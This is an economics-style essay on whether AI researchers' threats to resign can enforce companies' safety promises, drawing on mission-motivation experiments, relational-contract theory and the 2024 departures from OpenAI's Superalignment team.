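### Do people work harder for a mission?

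Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, tested the model with staff from the German branch of World Vision, a humanitarian charity. Of the branch's 160 full-time employees, 42 took part online. Each acted as a worker, with a student as the employer.

The workers chose an effort level e from 1 to 15, at a cost of e²/2 points. For each unit of effort, the employer paid them 1, 5 or 10 points and kept 20 points minus that rate. Each unit also generated a donation of 20 points, which went to the worker's favorite aid project in one version and to a local theater in the other. The workers stated the effort they would choose at each pay rate in both versions, six decisions in all. A purely selfish worker would choose an effort equal to the pay rate.

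| Pay per unit of effort | Average effort for the aid project | Average effort for the theater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 | 5.02 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 8.74 | 7.52 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 11.48 | 11.10 | 0.38 |

People worked harder for the mission they cared about, as the model predicts. They put in 32% more effort at the lowest pay rate but only 3% more at the highest, where the difference was marginally significant. The model doesn't predict this decline. Gerhards attributes it to high pay crowding out the desire to help. If that's right, a shared mission might add little to the effort of someone who already holds millions of dollars in company shares. But the workers in this experiment earned about €17 each on average, so we can't infer much from it about people that wealthy.

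Employers paid more when the donation went to the aid project. The model predicts the opposite, that they would pay less to workers who share the mission, because those workers need less encouragement. Most employers thought the lowest rate would earn them the most, but they often chose a higher one. Those who cared most about the charity tended to pay the most, perhaps because they wanted to increase the donation.

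Gerhards repeated the experiment with 72 students as the workers and found a similar pattern of effort. This suggests that a mission can motivate people who didn't choose a career in charity. However, *The incentive effects of missions* (Gerhards, 2015) added a third study, in which people played the game repeatedly in a laboratory, and found no effect of the mission.

Other experiments mostly support the basic idea. Carpenter and Gong had people do a real task for organizations whose missions they did or didn't share. Sharing the mission strongly motivated workers, and performance pay mainly increased the effort of those who didn't share it. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* found that workers tried harder when their effort generated a donation, even if someone else had picked the charity. In that study, employers who didn't care about the mission exploited workers who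 did.

So the prediction about effort has reasonable support, at least at low stakes. But Gerhards's workers knew where their donation would go before they chose how hard to work, and the money went there. The experiment did not test how they would react if they learned afterwards that it had gone to the theater instead.

### When the mission changes after the hiring

The model also doesn't cover an employer that unexpectedly changes the mission after hiring. In its main version, the mission is fixed when the employer and worker agree to work together. Besley and Ghatak say the mission can also be seen as a choice the employer makes after hiring, when no contract can specify it. Even then, the worker knows what the employer prefers, so the choice doesn't surprise her. By contrast, a company that breaks a safety promise changes the mission after researchers have joined, and often after they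 have done much of the work.

The example of the company that compromises shows why a company might break its promise about the mission. Suppose it promises the compromise mission of 0.5, and the researcher believes it. She puts in an effort of 0.355 for a bonus of 0.1. Once she has done the work, the company switches to the mission it always preferred.

| What the company does | Its payoff |
|---|---|
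| Openly follows its own preferred mission | 0.096 |
| Promises the compromise and keeps its word | 0.126 |
| Promises the compromise, then breaks its word after she has done the work | 0.142 |

The company does best by making the promise and then breaking it, which leaves the researcher with about a quarter of the payoff she expected. But if she expects the company to break the promise, she won't believe it, and the company will get a payoff of only 0.096. The company would do better than that if it could commit itself to keeping the promise. A company that has to keep hiring also has some reason to protect its reputation.

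Besley and Ghatak discuss this problem briefly, without modelling it, under the name "mission drift". If workers expect the employer to move away from its mission, it will struggle to recruit people who care about that mission. If they don't expect it, existing staff will lose motivation when the mission changes. Besley and Ghatak suggest a board of trustees to guard the mission, and leaders who believe in it.

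In 2000, Patrick Francois identified a related difficulty in a paper on why government might provide some public services better than private companies. The paper concerns donated effort, the unpaid extra work people do because they care about the result. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to give up her weekend to run an extra test on a model. If she doesn't, the company's owner will pay someone else to run it, because a faulty model would cost him money. Her unpaid work would save him that expense without making anyone safer, so she stays at home. The owner would like to promise not to pay someone else, but she knows he would do it anyway. Managers who don't keep the profits have less reason to pay for a replacement, so her effort can make a difference.

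This argument only partly fits AI safety, where the usual worry is that the company won't run the test at all. In that case her weekend's work does matter, if the company acts on what she finds.

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer explained in 2001 how nonprofit status can make an employer's promises more believable. A company's owner who saves $1 million by cutting corners can keep the money, while the head of a nonprofit can only enjoy it indirectly, through a nicer office or an easier job. If those perks are worth $300,000 to her, and she would pay $500,000 to avoid the guilt and embarrassment of cutting corners, she won't do it, although an owner with the same conscience would. Workers, donors and customers can therefore trust her somewhat more, even without a contract covering the corners she might cut.

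Besley and Ghatak likewise conclude that if an employer could put its mission in a contract, nonprofit status would make no difference to its staff.

### OpenAI's nonprofit as a promise to its staff

OpenAI is the obvious test of these ideas because it started as a nonprofit. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, quotes an email that Sam Altman wrote in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He suggested a nonprofit structure under which the technology would belong to the world and staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so people in the field. So the plan from the start was to offer researchers both a mission and money.

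In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise more capital. The nonprofit's board kept control, and OpenAI capped what investors and employees could earn. All investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". According to Lawfare, duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit" under the operating agreement.

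This looks a lot like Glaeser and Shleifer's solution. The cap limited what anyone could gain by betraying the mission, and the two attorneys general could enforce the board's legal duty to pursue it. Employees may have relied on these arrangements more than on executives' good intentions.

In late 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that, according to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), would have changed the nonprofit's control, the caps on returns and the legal framework that required managers to put safety ahead of profit.

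In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to accept a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to Firstpost, they claimed that OpenAI had often used its structure to recruit, regularly assuring employees that nonprofit control was "critical" to the mission. They argued that removing that control would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders" who had joined because of these commitments. The Decoder reports that the former employees called the structure a critical condition of their involvement. One of them, Todor Markov, said that OpenAI's charter and mission had been "used all along as a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public", according to Fortune (2025).

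This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI used nonprofit control to recruit and that this worked on at least some people. But these were twelve people who felt strongly enough to go to court, and they were describing their motives years later. No court tested their claims either. The judge rejected the brief because it made factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions she had to decide.

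OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. Its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public benefit alongside its shareholders' interests. OpenAI added that Anthropic had the same structure and that some of the former employees now worked there. This counts against the idea that they would work only for a nonprofit. But someone can reasonably join a company that never promised nonprofit control and still resent one that promised it and then tried to remove it.

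Ten former employees signed Not for Private Gain later the same month. Fortune notes that five of them had also signed the brief, so 17 people signed one or both. The letter mostly argues from charity law and says little about why anyone joined, but it quotes a court filing in which OpenAI gave a very different account of how its structure affected hiring. OpenAI said the structure created "challenges in attracting new investment and retaining and attracting highly skilled personnel". Its competitors could all offer conventional equity, which current and prospective employees wanted.

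Both accounts could be true. In the model's terms, nonprofit control raised θ for some researchers, while the unusual equity held down b for everyone. As OpenAI grew and its rivals offered more, it may have decided that it needed the extra b more than the extra θ. The accounts could also apply to different people, since those who joined a small laboratory in 2018 were probably less interested in money than those who joined one of the world's most valuable start-ups in 2024.

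OpenAI announced its conversion in October 2025. Not for Private Gain (2026), an update from the people behind the letter, called the conversion a major loss for the public. It acknowledged that the nonprofit had kept one critical responsibility, since its safety committee is supposed to be able to block a model's release.

The staff probably did not win that concession. The people who complained had already left, so they had no work to withhold, and they were appealing to officials who had legal power over the company. There is also little sign that the plan hurt recruitment. OpenAI still hired far more researchers than it lost in 2025, though hiring figures don't include people who decided not to apply.

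### Which mission do researchers share?

Researchers may not all take an AI developer's mission to mean safety. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI also says there that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence over how things turn out. In 2019, Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI", but for AGI to go well for the world. A researcher who joined to be among the first to build AGI could still feel that she was serving the mission.

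The staff's threat to leave over Altman's firing in November 2023 suggests that many of them saw it her way, or at least didn't put nonprofit control first. They may have thought the board had acted badly, or worried about their shares, but they still sided against the nonprofit's board, which was supposed to protect the mission, when it used its power.

In Besley and Ghatak's model, different types of workers value different missions, and no mission is better than another. A change of mission that lowers θ for one type can raise it for another. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 40 care most about safety and 60 care most about building AGI first. Each researcher is worth 0.16 to the company if they share its mission and 0.09 if they don't. If the company switches its mission from safety to speed, its total payoff rises from 11.8 to 13.2, before counting any commercial gain.

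If 40 of those 60 researchers care only about money, the switch instead lowers the total from 10.7 to 9.3. Each of those 40 is worth 0.0625 to the company whatever its mission. The safety-motivated researchers are still only 40% of the staff, but they outnumber those who would welcome the switch by two to one.

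## When does the threat of losing staff make a promise credible?

In Besley and Ghatak's model, nobody resigns as long as the company finds them worth keeping, but people who say that staff can enforce safety promises are usually thinking of the threat to resign. That threat works only if enough researchers would rather leave than stay once the company has broken its promise, and the company would rather keep its promise than lose them.

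The two conditions below are an original illustration of those choices, not a published model, and all the numbers in them are invented.

### When a researcher leaves

Let M be a researcher's moral loss from staying, meaning the most money she would give up to avoid working for a company that has broken its promise. Leaving costs her P, the pay she would have earned by staying, and E, the unvested equity she forfeits. In return she gets O, everything that her best outside offer would pay over the same period. She leaves if

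M > P + E − O

Suppose a researcher would earn $1 million in salary and $4 million in vesting shares over the next two years if she stayed, and a rival offers her $3 million. Leaving would cost her $2 million, so she leaves only if her moral loss from staying, M, is more than $2 million. If the rival raises its offer to $4.5 million, she leaves if M is more than $500,000.

If the rival offers $6 million, leaving makes her richer, and she would probably go whether or not the company kept its promise, so the company shouldn't count her departure as a consequence of breaking it. The threat depends on people who would lose money by leaving, but less than M, because they stay if the company keeps its promise and leave if it doesn't.

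### When the company keeps its promise

The company gains G by breaking the promise. With probability d, its staff find out. N researchers then leave, each departure costs the company R, and hiring in future costs it an extra H because candidates trust it less. It keeps the promise if

G ≤ d × (N × R + H)

Suppose G = $500 million, d = 0.8, R = $15 million and H = $100 million. If 20 researchers would leave, the expected cost of breaking the promise is 0.8 × ($300 million + $100 million), or $320 million. That is less than the $500 million gain, so the company breaks the promise. If 50 would leave, the expected cost is $680 million, so the company keeps it. The expected cost equals the gain when 35 researchers would leave.

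| What changes | Researchers who must be ready to leave |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 |
| Staff have a 40% chance of finding out instead of 80% | 77 |
| Each departure costs the company $5 million instead of $15 million | 105 |
| Future hiring doesn't suffer at all | 42 |
| Breaking the promise gains $2 billion instead of $500 million | 160 |

With only 20 people ready to leave, the promise fails even if staff are certain to find out, because losing them would cost the company only $400 million. With 50, it fails if the chance that staff find out is below about 59%. N depends heavily on unvested equity, d on who inside the company can see the relevant facts, and R on how quickly the company can find replacements.

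A gain of $500 million is small for a leading AI developer. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10% at a company with Anthropic's reported revenue of $81 billion a year. A safety promise that delays the model by two months would cost the company about $1.35 billion in revenue. If all of that were profit, 106 researchers would have to be ready to leave for the promise to be credible.

But the loss of staff doesn't have to be the whole penalty. If the company also expects to lose $200 million through fines, lawsuits and customers' distrust, 19 researchers are enough in the original example. Their threat to leave could then make the company keep its promise, even though it would fail by itself.

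Executives have to guess all these numbers, and they act on their guesses. If fifty researchers would certainly resign but the chief executive expects only ten to, the other forty have no influence on the decision.

### Promises without a court

Economists would call the understanding between an AI company and its researchers a relational contract. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines this as an informal agreement that lasts because both sides value their future relationship. Unlike a formal contract, whose terms must be stated in advance and in a form a court can check, a relational contract can depend on things only the two sides can see, such as whether a safety team got the computing power it needed. But since no court will enforce it, it lasts only if each side does better by honoring it than by cheating.

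In the model, a worker produces something in each period and the company promises her a bonus, b, if it turns out well. Both of them can see how it turned out, but neither can prove it to a court. The company could take her work and refuse to pay. It would save b, but she would never rely on its promises again. If the company earns T a year with her trust and S a year without it, and the interest rate is r, it pays the bonus as long as

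b ≤ (T − S) / r

A company will keep a safety promise if its researchers' trust is worth more than what it would gain by breaking the promise (G). If that trust brings in a yearly sum forever, its value today is the yearly sum divided by the interest rate. For example, if trust is worth an extra $100 million a year and the interest rate is 10%, it is worth $1 billion today, so the company won't break the promise to gain $500 million.

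S matters as much as T, because a company that could do almost as well with researchers who care only about money has little to lose by breaking its promises to those who care about safety. Baker and colleagues show that a good enough fallback can make an otherwise valuable agreement impossible to sustain.

Their main result is about ownership, and it puts employees in a weaker position than independent suppliers. A customer who cheats a supplier still has to buy the product, because the supplier owns it and could sell it to someone else, whereas an employer already owns what its employee has made. An AI researcher who resigns leaves behind her code, her experimental results and the model she helped to train. She can withhold only her future work and what she knows, so her threat to leave is weakest just after she has finished the most valuable part of the job.

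The model also assumes that the worker never trusts the company again. This is a stronger assumption for an AI developer, which keeps hiring new people who never experienced the breach. In the illustration above, H is large only if candidates hear about the broken promise and hold it against the company.

### Why a race makes promises weaker

Trust has value only if the company expects to need it for long enough. Baker and colleagues note that their model of an endless relationship can also describe one that ends at a random date. The table shows how quickly the value of trust in the example falls as the risk of the relationship ending rises, assuming the company gets $100 million at the end of each year in which the relationship survives.

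| Chance each year that the relationship ends | Value today of the researchers' trust |
|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion |
| 5% | $633 million |
| 10% | $450 million |
| 20% | $267 million |
| 50% | $83 million |

A yearly risk of a little over 8% is enough to make the company break a promise for a gain of $500 million.

An executive could easily believe the risk is much higher than that. She may think that AI systems will soon do most AI research, so her company will no longer need the goodwill of human researchers, or that one company will soon be so far ahead that the others can't catch up. She will act on her belief even if it is wrong.

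A known end date would undermine the promise even more than a random one. In the final year, the company has no future trust to protect, so it breaks its promise. If researchers foresee this, the company has no trust to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. People often cooperate for longer than this reasoning implies, but widespread talk of an approaching end could still damage trust before it arrives.

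G also rises when a developer believes the race will end soon. If the first company to build a certain kind of AI will keep its lead, releasing a model three months earlier could be worth far more than three months of sales.

A race raises both G and the cost of departures, so the effect of a higher G is less clear than it looks. Suppose breaking the promise saves the company 90 days and each resignation delays it by two. If staff are sure to find out, the company will keep its word only if it expects at least 45 resignations, whether a day is worth $1 million or $1 billion, because the value of a day cancels out. But the cost of future hiring doesn't grow in the same way, and a company that expects to stop hiring can ignore it.

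Researchers who believe the race will end soon may also behave differently. A safety promise matters most just before the most dangerous models arrive, so M should rise. E also rises if they expect the winner's shares to rise sharply and their own company looks likely to win. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### Leaving or arguing

Staff can object by resigning or by staying and trying to change the organization. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called these two responses to an organization that gets worse "exit" and "voice." Loyal members are slower to leave and more likely to complain first.

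In a later article with the same main title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974), Hirschman argued that people are more likely to use voice when the public interest is at stake. If a company's food starts to taste worse, customers buy something else, but if it becomes a health hazard, some of them protest. By this reasoning, researchers who think their employer has become reckless will often stay and argue.

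One of his examples was shareholders, who were usually advised to sell if they disliked a company's management. But when students and faculty at American universities objected to corporate pollution and discrimination in the early 1970s, the universities generally kept their shares and pressed the companies to change. A book that came out of discussions at Yale recommended selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed.

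Studies of customers support parts of the theory. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, treat complaints as part of a relational contract between a company and its customers. Their model implies that people complain more in markets that a few companies dominate, and they tested it on tweets to major American airlines. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, found considerable support for Hirschman's ideas in complaints about local telephone service. Only a few companies build frontier models, so one would expect their researchers to complain a lot. But a researcher who complains about her boss may suffer for it, while a customer who complains about a late flight risks almost nothing.

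Managers have more reason to listen to a researcher who might leave, but once she has left, she can no longer argue in meetings, refuse a task or threaten to resign. Those who care most about the promise tend to leave first, so with each round of resignations the remaining staff become less likely to object.

Using the earlier numbers, suppose 50 researchers would resign over a serious breach that gains the company $500 million. Losing them would cost $680 million, so the company keeps that promise. A smaller breach would gain it $350 million, and only the 20 most committed researchers would resign over it, at an expected cost of $320 million. The company goes ahead, and those 20 leave. Only 30 of the original group then remain to resign over the serious breach. Losing them would cost $440 million, which is less than the $500 million gain, so their threat no longer deters the company.

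The company will replace the 20 researchers who leave, but the new ones will join knowing that it has broken a promise. Some may care about safety as much as their predecessors did, but on average they probably care less, or at least expect less of their employer.

When a company breaks a safety promise, a safety-motivated researcher who threatened to quit may think that the company will be more dangerous without her and that leaving won't undo the breach. If she cares only about results, she could reasonably stay. Managers who know she thinks this way can discount her threat in advance. The threat is more believable from someone who refuses to take part in what she considers wrong, even when refusing does no good.

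Managers also learn little from departures. Hirschman contrasts the detail that voice can provide with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". If a researcher says only that she is leaving to pursue new opportunities, her manager may not learn that she objected to anything.

When researchers leave, a company's headcount may not fall. Hirschman describes dissatisfied customers who switch between equally bad suppliers, so that each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. AI companies could be in a similar position if they all weaken their promises at around the same time. Suppose four companies each lose 50 unhappy researchers and hire 50 from the other three. Each suffers some disruption, but none is short of staff, and none has a strong reason to restore its promise.

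### Why each researcher would rather someone else resigned

One resignation can cost a researcher millions of dollars and have almost no effect on what the company does. In the example, each departure costs the company $15 million, or 3% of what it gains by breaking the promise.

Suppose that resignations are final and that the company would restore a broken promise if 35 researchers resigned. Restoring the promise is worth $10 million to one researcher, and resigning would cost her $2 million. Her resignation changes the outcome only if exactly 34 others also resign. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of that, her expected benefit from resigning is $500,000, which is less than the $2 million cost. She therefore stays, although she and 34 colleagues would all be better off if they all resigned.

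Everyone who wants the promise restored faces a free-rider problem. They all benefit if it is restored, including those who risked nothing, so each would like the others to take the risk. Hirschman thought that people who seem apathetic about public issues often care strongly but hope somebody else will act. An executive who sees no protest may therefore underestimate how much staff care.

The problem mainly affects people who want to change what the company does. Someone who can't bear to take part ends her moral loss, M, by leaving, whatever anyone else does, so she doesn't need to believe that her departure will make a difference. N may therefore consist largely of people with strong personal objections, while many who agree with them stay.

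Researchers could reduce the problem with a conditional pledge, in which each agrees to leave only if at least 34 others do the same. That way, nobody risks resigning alone. A trusted outsider could keep the names secret and tell the company only how many people had signed. Some signatories would still back out when it was time to resign, particularly if large blocks of their shares were about to vest, and executives would take that into account.

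Hirschman also saw that taking part in a cause can itself be rewarding, which works against free-riding because people start to want to protest instead of treating it as a burden. He had in mind the demonstrations after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970. This makes N very hard to predict, because a company might have 20 unhappy researchers one week and several hundred the next. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, it presumably did not expect most of the staff to threaten to leave.

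A sudden protest is hard to predict, though. The prospect of one may frighten executives into caution, but it may never happen, and executives who have broken one promise without a walkout will be less afraid to break another.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Researchers can't threaten to leave over a broken promise unless they and the company roughly agree on what would break it. Gibbons and Henderson (2012) point out in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* that many important workplace agreements depend on actions that nobody can fully specify in advance. For example, the manufacturer Lincoln Electric owes part of its long success to bonuses that both managers and workers consider fair, but nobody could write a manual that specifies the fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year.

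Such agreements must overcome the problems of credibility, which is whether the worker should believe the promise, and clarity, which is whether both sides understand it in the same way. Gibbons and Henderson argue that a company might in principle gain credibility at once, but that clarity may take time to develop. AI developers have had little time to develop it. They made some of their promises about models that didn't exist yet, and most of their researchers have never seen how the company interprets a promise under pressure.

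In a later essay, Gibbons takes up the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that relational contracts are "deals that start when you sign them". This description fits safety frameworks well, because a company that promises "adequate" safeguards still has to decide what is adequate. It will usually decide when it has a finished model it wants to sell.

The threat is weaker when staff disagree about what a promise means. If 50 researchers would leave over a clear breach but only half of them consider a particular decision a breach, 25 would leave, and the expected cost to the company falls from $680 million to $380 million. A company can therefore break a promise at lower cost by choosing a decision that its staff disagree about. Vague wording makes such decisions easier to find, but if the wording is very precise, the company can stop just short of a breach.

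A company may lose even fewer researchers if it weakens a promise gradually. Suppose breaking the whole promise would cause a researcher a moral loss equivalent to $5 million, and leaving would cost her $2 million. If the company breaks the promise all at once, she leaves. If it weakens the promise in five equal steps and she judges each against the previous version, she stays through all five, because each time she compares a loss of $1 million with a cost of $2 million.

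She could avoid the trap by comparing each version with the original promise. She would then leave after the third step, when her total loss reached $3 million, but the company would already have made most of the change. Newer colleagues might not leave with her. Someone who arrived after the second step accepted a weaker promise and would see a much smaller breach. Anthropic's researchers may have joined under quite different promises, since the company kept revising its policy while it was hiring quickly.

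Revising a promise doesn't always weaken it, and some weakening is reasonable. A company may find that a test it promised to run measures nothing useful. Baker and colleagues count the ability to adapt to new information as an advantage of relational contracts over formal ones. But a company with a selfish reason to drop a safeguard will also say that it has learned something. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to see the evidence behind a revision before the model comes out.

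### Why a successful threat is hard to observe

When executives keep a promise for fear of a walkout, nobody resigns, and an outsider can't tell whether they kept it out of fear, out of good intentions, or because they had nothing to gain by breaking it. Counting resignations can therefore understate researchers' power. In the original example, the company breaks its promise only when it expects fewer than 35 people to leave. If its forecasts are good, an outsider will see breaches followed by five, 12 or 20 resignations, but never by 50. She might conclude that researchers would never leave in large numbers, even though the prospect of larger walkouts has prevented several other breaches.

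The same reasoning makes the claim that staff enforce safety promises too easy to defend. Its supporters can treat resignations as proof of how much researchers care, and a lack of resignations as proof of how well the threat works. For the claim to mean much, some outcomes have to count against it. If a large and obvious breach causes few resignations, that is fairly strong evidence that N is small. The same is true if a company goes ahead after a well-organized warning from its staff and then carries on without much trouble.

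Evidence that the threat of losing staff influences companies would most likely come from documented cases. Staff sometimes threaten to resign in an open letter, as OpenAI's did in November 2023, and the company may then visibly change course. Emails and minutes disclosed in a lawsuit might also show executives discussing who would resign.

Another test would compare promises that researchers can check with similar ones that only managers can check. Researchers can see whether a safety team gets the computing power it was promised, while the public usually can't. Only a few managers may be able to see whether executives keep a promise about what they will tell the board. If fear of losing staff matters, we would expect companies to keep the first kind of promise more often.

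## What did the 2024 resignations at OpenAI achieve?

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its existing computing power to research on controlling very advanced AI. The team it created for this work apparently received only a small part of that, and in 2024 both of the team's leaders and many of its researchers resigned. They knew and cared about the shortfall, so their resignations are a good test of whether losing safety researchers hurts a company enough to make it keep its promise.

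### The promise of 20%

OpenAI called the new group the Superalignment team. Jan Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, which AI researchers need for their experiments. In the same post, OpenAI urged machine-learning experts who had never worked on safety to switch fields and apply.

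The promise was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it would have later. If the company's computing power had quadrupled by 2025, the whole four-year pledge would have been 5% of the new total. The schedule was also unclear. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the team never learned whether to expect an equal share each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

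About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra computing power. These sources were anonymous, but two former members of the team supported their account publicly. Leike wrote that his researchers were sometimes "struggling for compute". William Saunders, a former member of technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024). Almost two years later, according to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

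OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. In a July 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research. OpenAI had promised much less than that, which shows how easy the promise was to misread. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted by NDTV). In these replies, neither OpenAI nor Altman said how much the Superalignment team had received.

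Altman's interpretation has some basis, since OpenAI wrote in a 2023 post that it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI systems far smarter than people to do what people intend. The post described work on the safety of current models, such as ChatGPT, as a separate effort, so counting all safety work toward the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep.

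OpenAI probably broke the spirit of its promise by giving too few resources to the team it had presented as its main bet. It can still deny breaking the promise's exact terms, because the four-year period it covers doesn't end until July 2027.

### Who left, and what they said

The six best-known departures of 2024 had quite different explanations.

| Researcher | Left | Main reason given in public | Next step |
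|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Early 2024 | Lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI | Called for regulation and outside testing |
| Ilya Sutskever | May 2024 | Wanted to pursue a project that mattered to him personally | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Disagreed with leaders about the company's priorities | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | August 2024 | Wanted to focus on alignment and do hands-on research | Anthropic, for about six months |
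| Miles Brundage | October 2024 | Thought he could be more effective outside | Independent policy work |
| Rosie Campbell | Late 2024 | OpenAI was closing her team | Work outside the company |

Only Leike and Saunders clearly said they left because of how OpenAI was handling safety. Schulman, a co-founder, said he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely.

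Sutskever's warm farewell is hard to take at face value. According to Click2Houston (2026), he confirmed in court in May 2026 that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a 2023 memo to the board. OpenAI's exit agreements also discouraged former employees from criticizing the company, so a researcher who said nothing about safety may still have left because of it.

Brundage and Campbell are intermediate cases. Brundage advised OpenAI on AGI readiness, roughly how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reported that both said they could do more from outside, and that Campbell also mentioned Brundage's departure and the closure of the AGI Readiness team. Campbell testified in 2026 that OpenAI had let team members look for other jobs in the company, but that she saw none that would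 let her do the work she wanted (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). A threat by Campbell to resign could hardly have protected the team, because OpenAI had already decided to close it.

Leike tried to change OpenAI before he left. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached "a breaking point". The managers therefore had some warning. In a parting message quoted by Goldman (2024), he told his colleagues that he believed they could change OpenAI's culture and was counting on them to do it, and he didn't ask them to leave with him.

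Losing Sutskever seems to have made it easier for OpenAI to deny the team the computing power it had promised. He stopped working at OpenAI after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, though he didn't formally leave until May 2024. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after that attempt, while another said the team had been short from the beginning. Sources also said Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

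### Did half of the safety staff leave?

The claim that about half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff left in 2024 comes from one person, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit that April. He told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI and about 16 remained. In a statement to Goldman, OpenAI praised its safety record but didn't address the numbers.

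His figure of about 14 departures is plausible. Goldman names ten people who had left, and Kokotajlo and Saunders make 12.

The fraction is less certain because it depends on whom he counted. According to Kahn, the Superalignment team alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI dissolved it in May. If Kokotajlo's 30 included all of them, at least nine must have left the company or dropped out of his count by August. He acknowledged that some had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. He had also left OpenAI four months earlier, although he still had friends there.

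His estimate is also weak evidence of why people left. Kokotajlo suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and wasn't ready for it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. He also said the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". Nobody had gathered pledges to resign unless the team got its computing power, so OpenAI's executives never had to weigh the loss of all 14 at once. By contrast, six months before Leike left, most of the staff had threatened to quit together if the board didn't bring Altman back.

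### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in the same week that Leike and Sutskever left, and reassigned its remaining members. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that the company needed to keep improving its safety work. According to Kahn, the approach they described emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones.

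Safety researchers may influence a model more when they work beside the people training it than when they work in a separate group, so moving them into ordinary research teams isn't necessarily a retreat. Holmes made a case for the move at the time in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while agreeing that critics had good reason to be skeptical. But the move may also make it harder for researchers to show that OpenAI has cut their work, since there is no separate safety team whose budget anyone can compare with the promise.

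Later in May 2024, OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions. In August it appointed Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, to its board, and he later chaired the committee. In May 2026 he testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). The committee is the most substantial reform to come after the resignations. It was probably at least partly a response to the criticism they caused, but it didn't give the researchers what they had asked for.

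OpenAI continued to close or reorganize its safety teams. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team in late 2024. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that it had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the team still existed, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had reported that senior members moved to existing teams, so the two accounts may partly describe the same arrangement.

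The number of people working on safety seems to have held up better than the teams. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety, and that other teams were doing some of the research Superalignment and AGI Readiness used to do (The Verge, *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). The figure of 200 can't be compared with Kokotajlo's 16, because it includes people who build guardrails for current products and investigate misuse.

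### What carried on as before

OpenAI's business shows no obvious sign of damage. In October 2024, five months after Leike resigned, the company raised $6.6 billion from investors at a valuation of $157 billion. A share buyback in 2026 valued it at $852 billion. ETV Bharat, citing people familiar with the matter, put its annual revenue at $24 billion at the end of 2025 and about $40 billion in August 2026.

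OpenAI also kept releasing models. It launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the week Sutskever and Leike left, and announced o1 that September. Saunders told the senators that o1 had beaten his own performance in an international computer science competition that OpenAI's earlier system couldn't qualify for.

OpenAI also kept hiring. In the summer of 2024, it hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer, which fits Kokotajlo's complaint that the company was turning toward products. Its research staff kept growing, as Zeki Data's figures for 2025 show.

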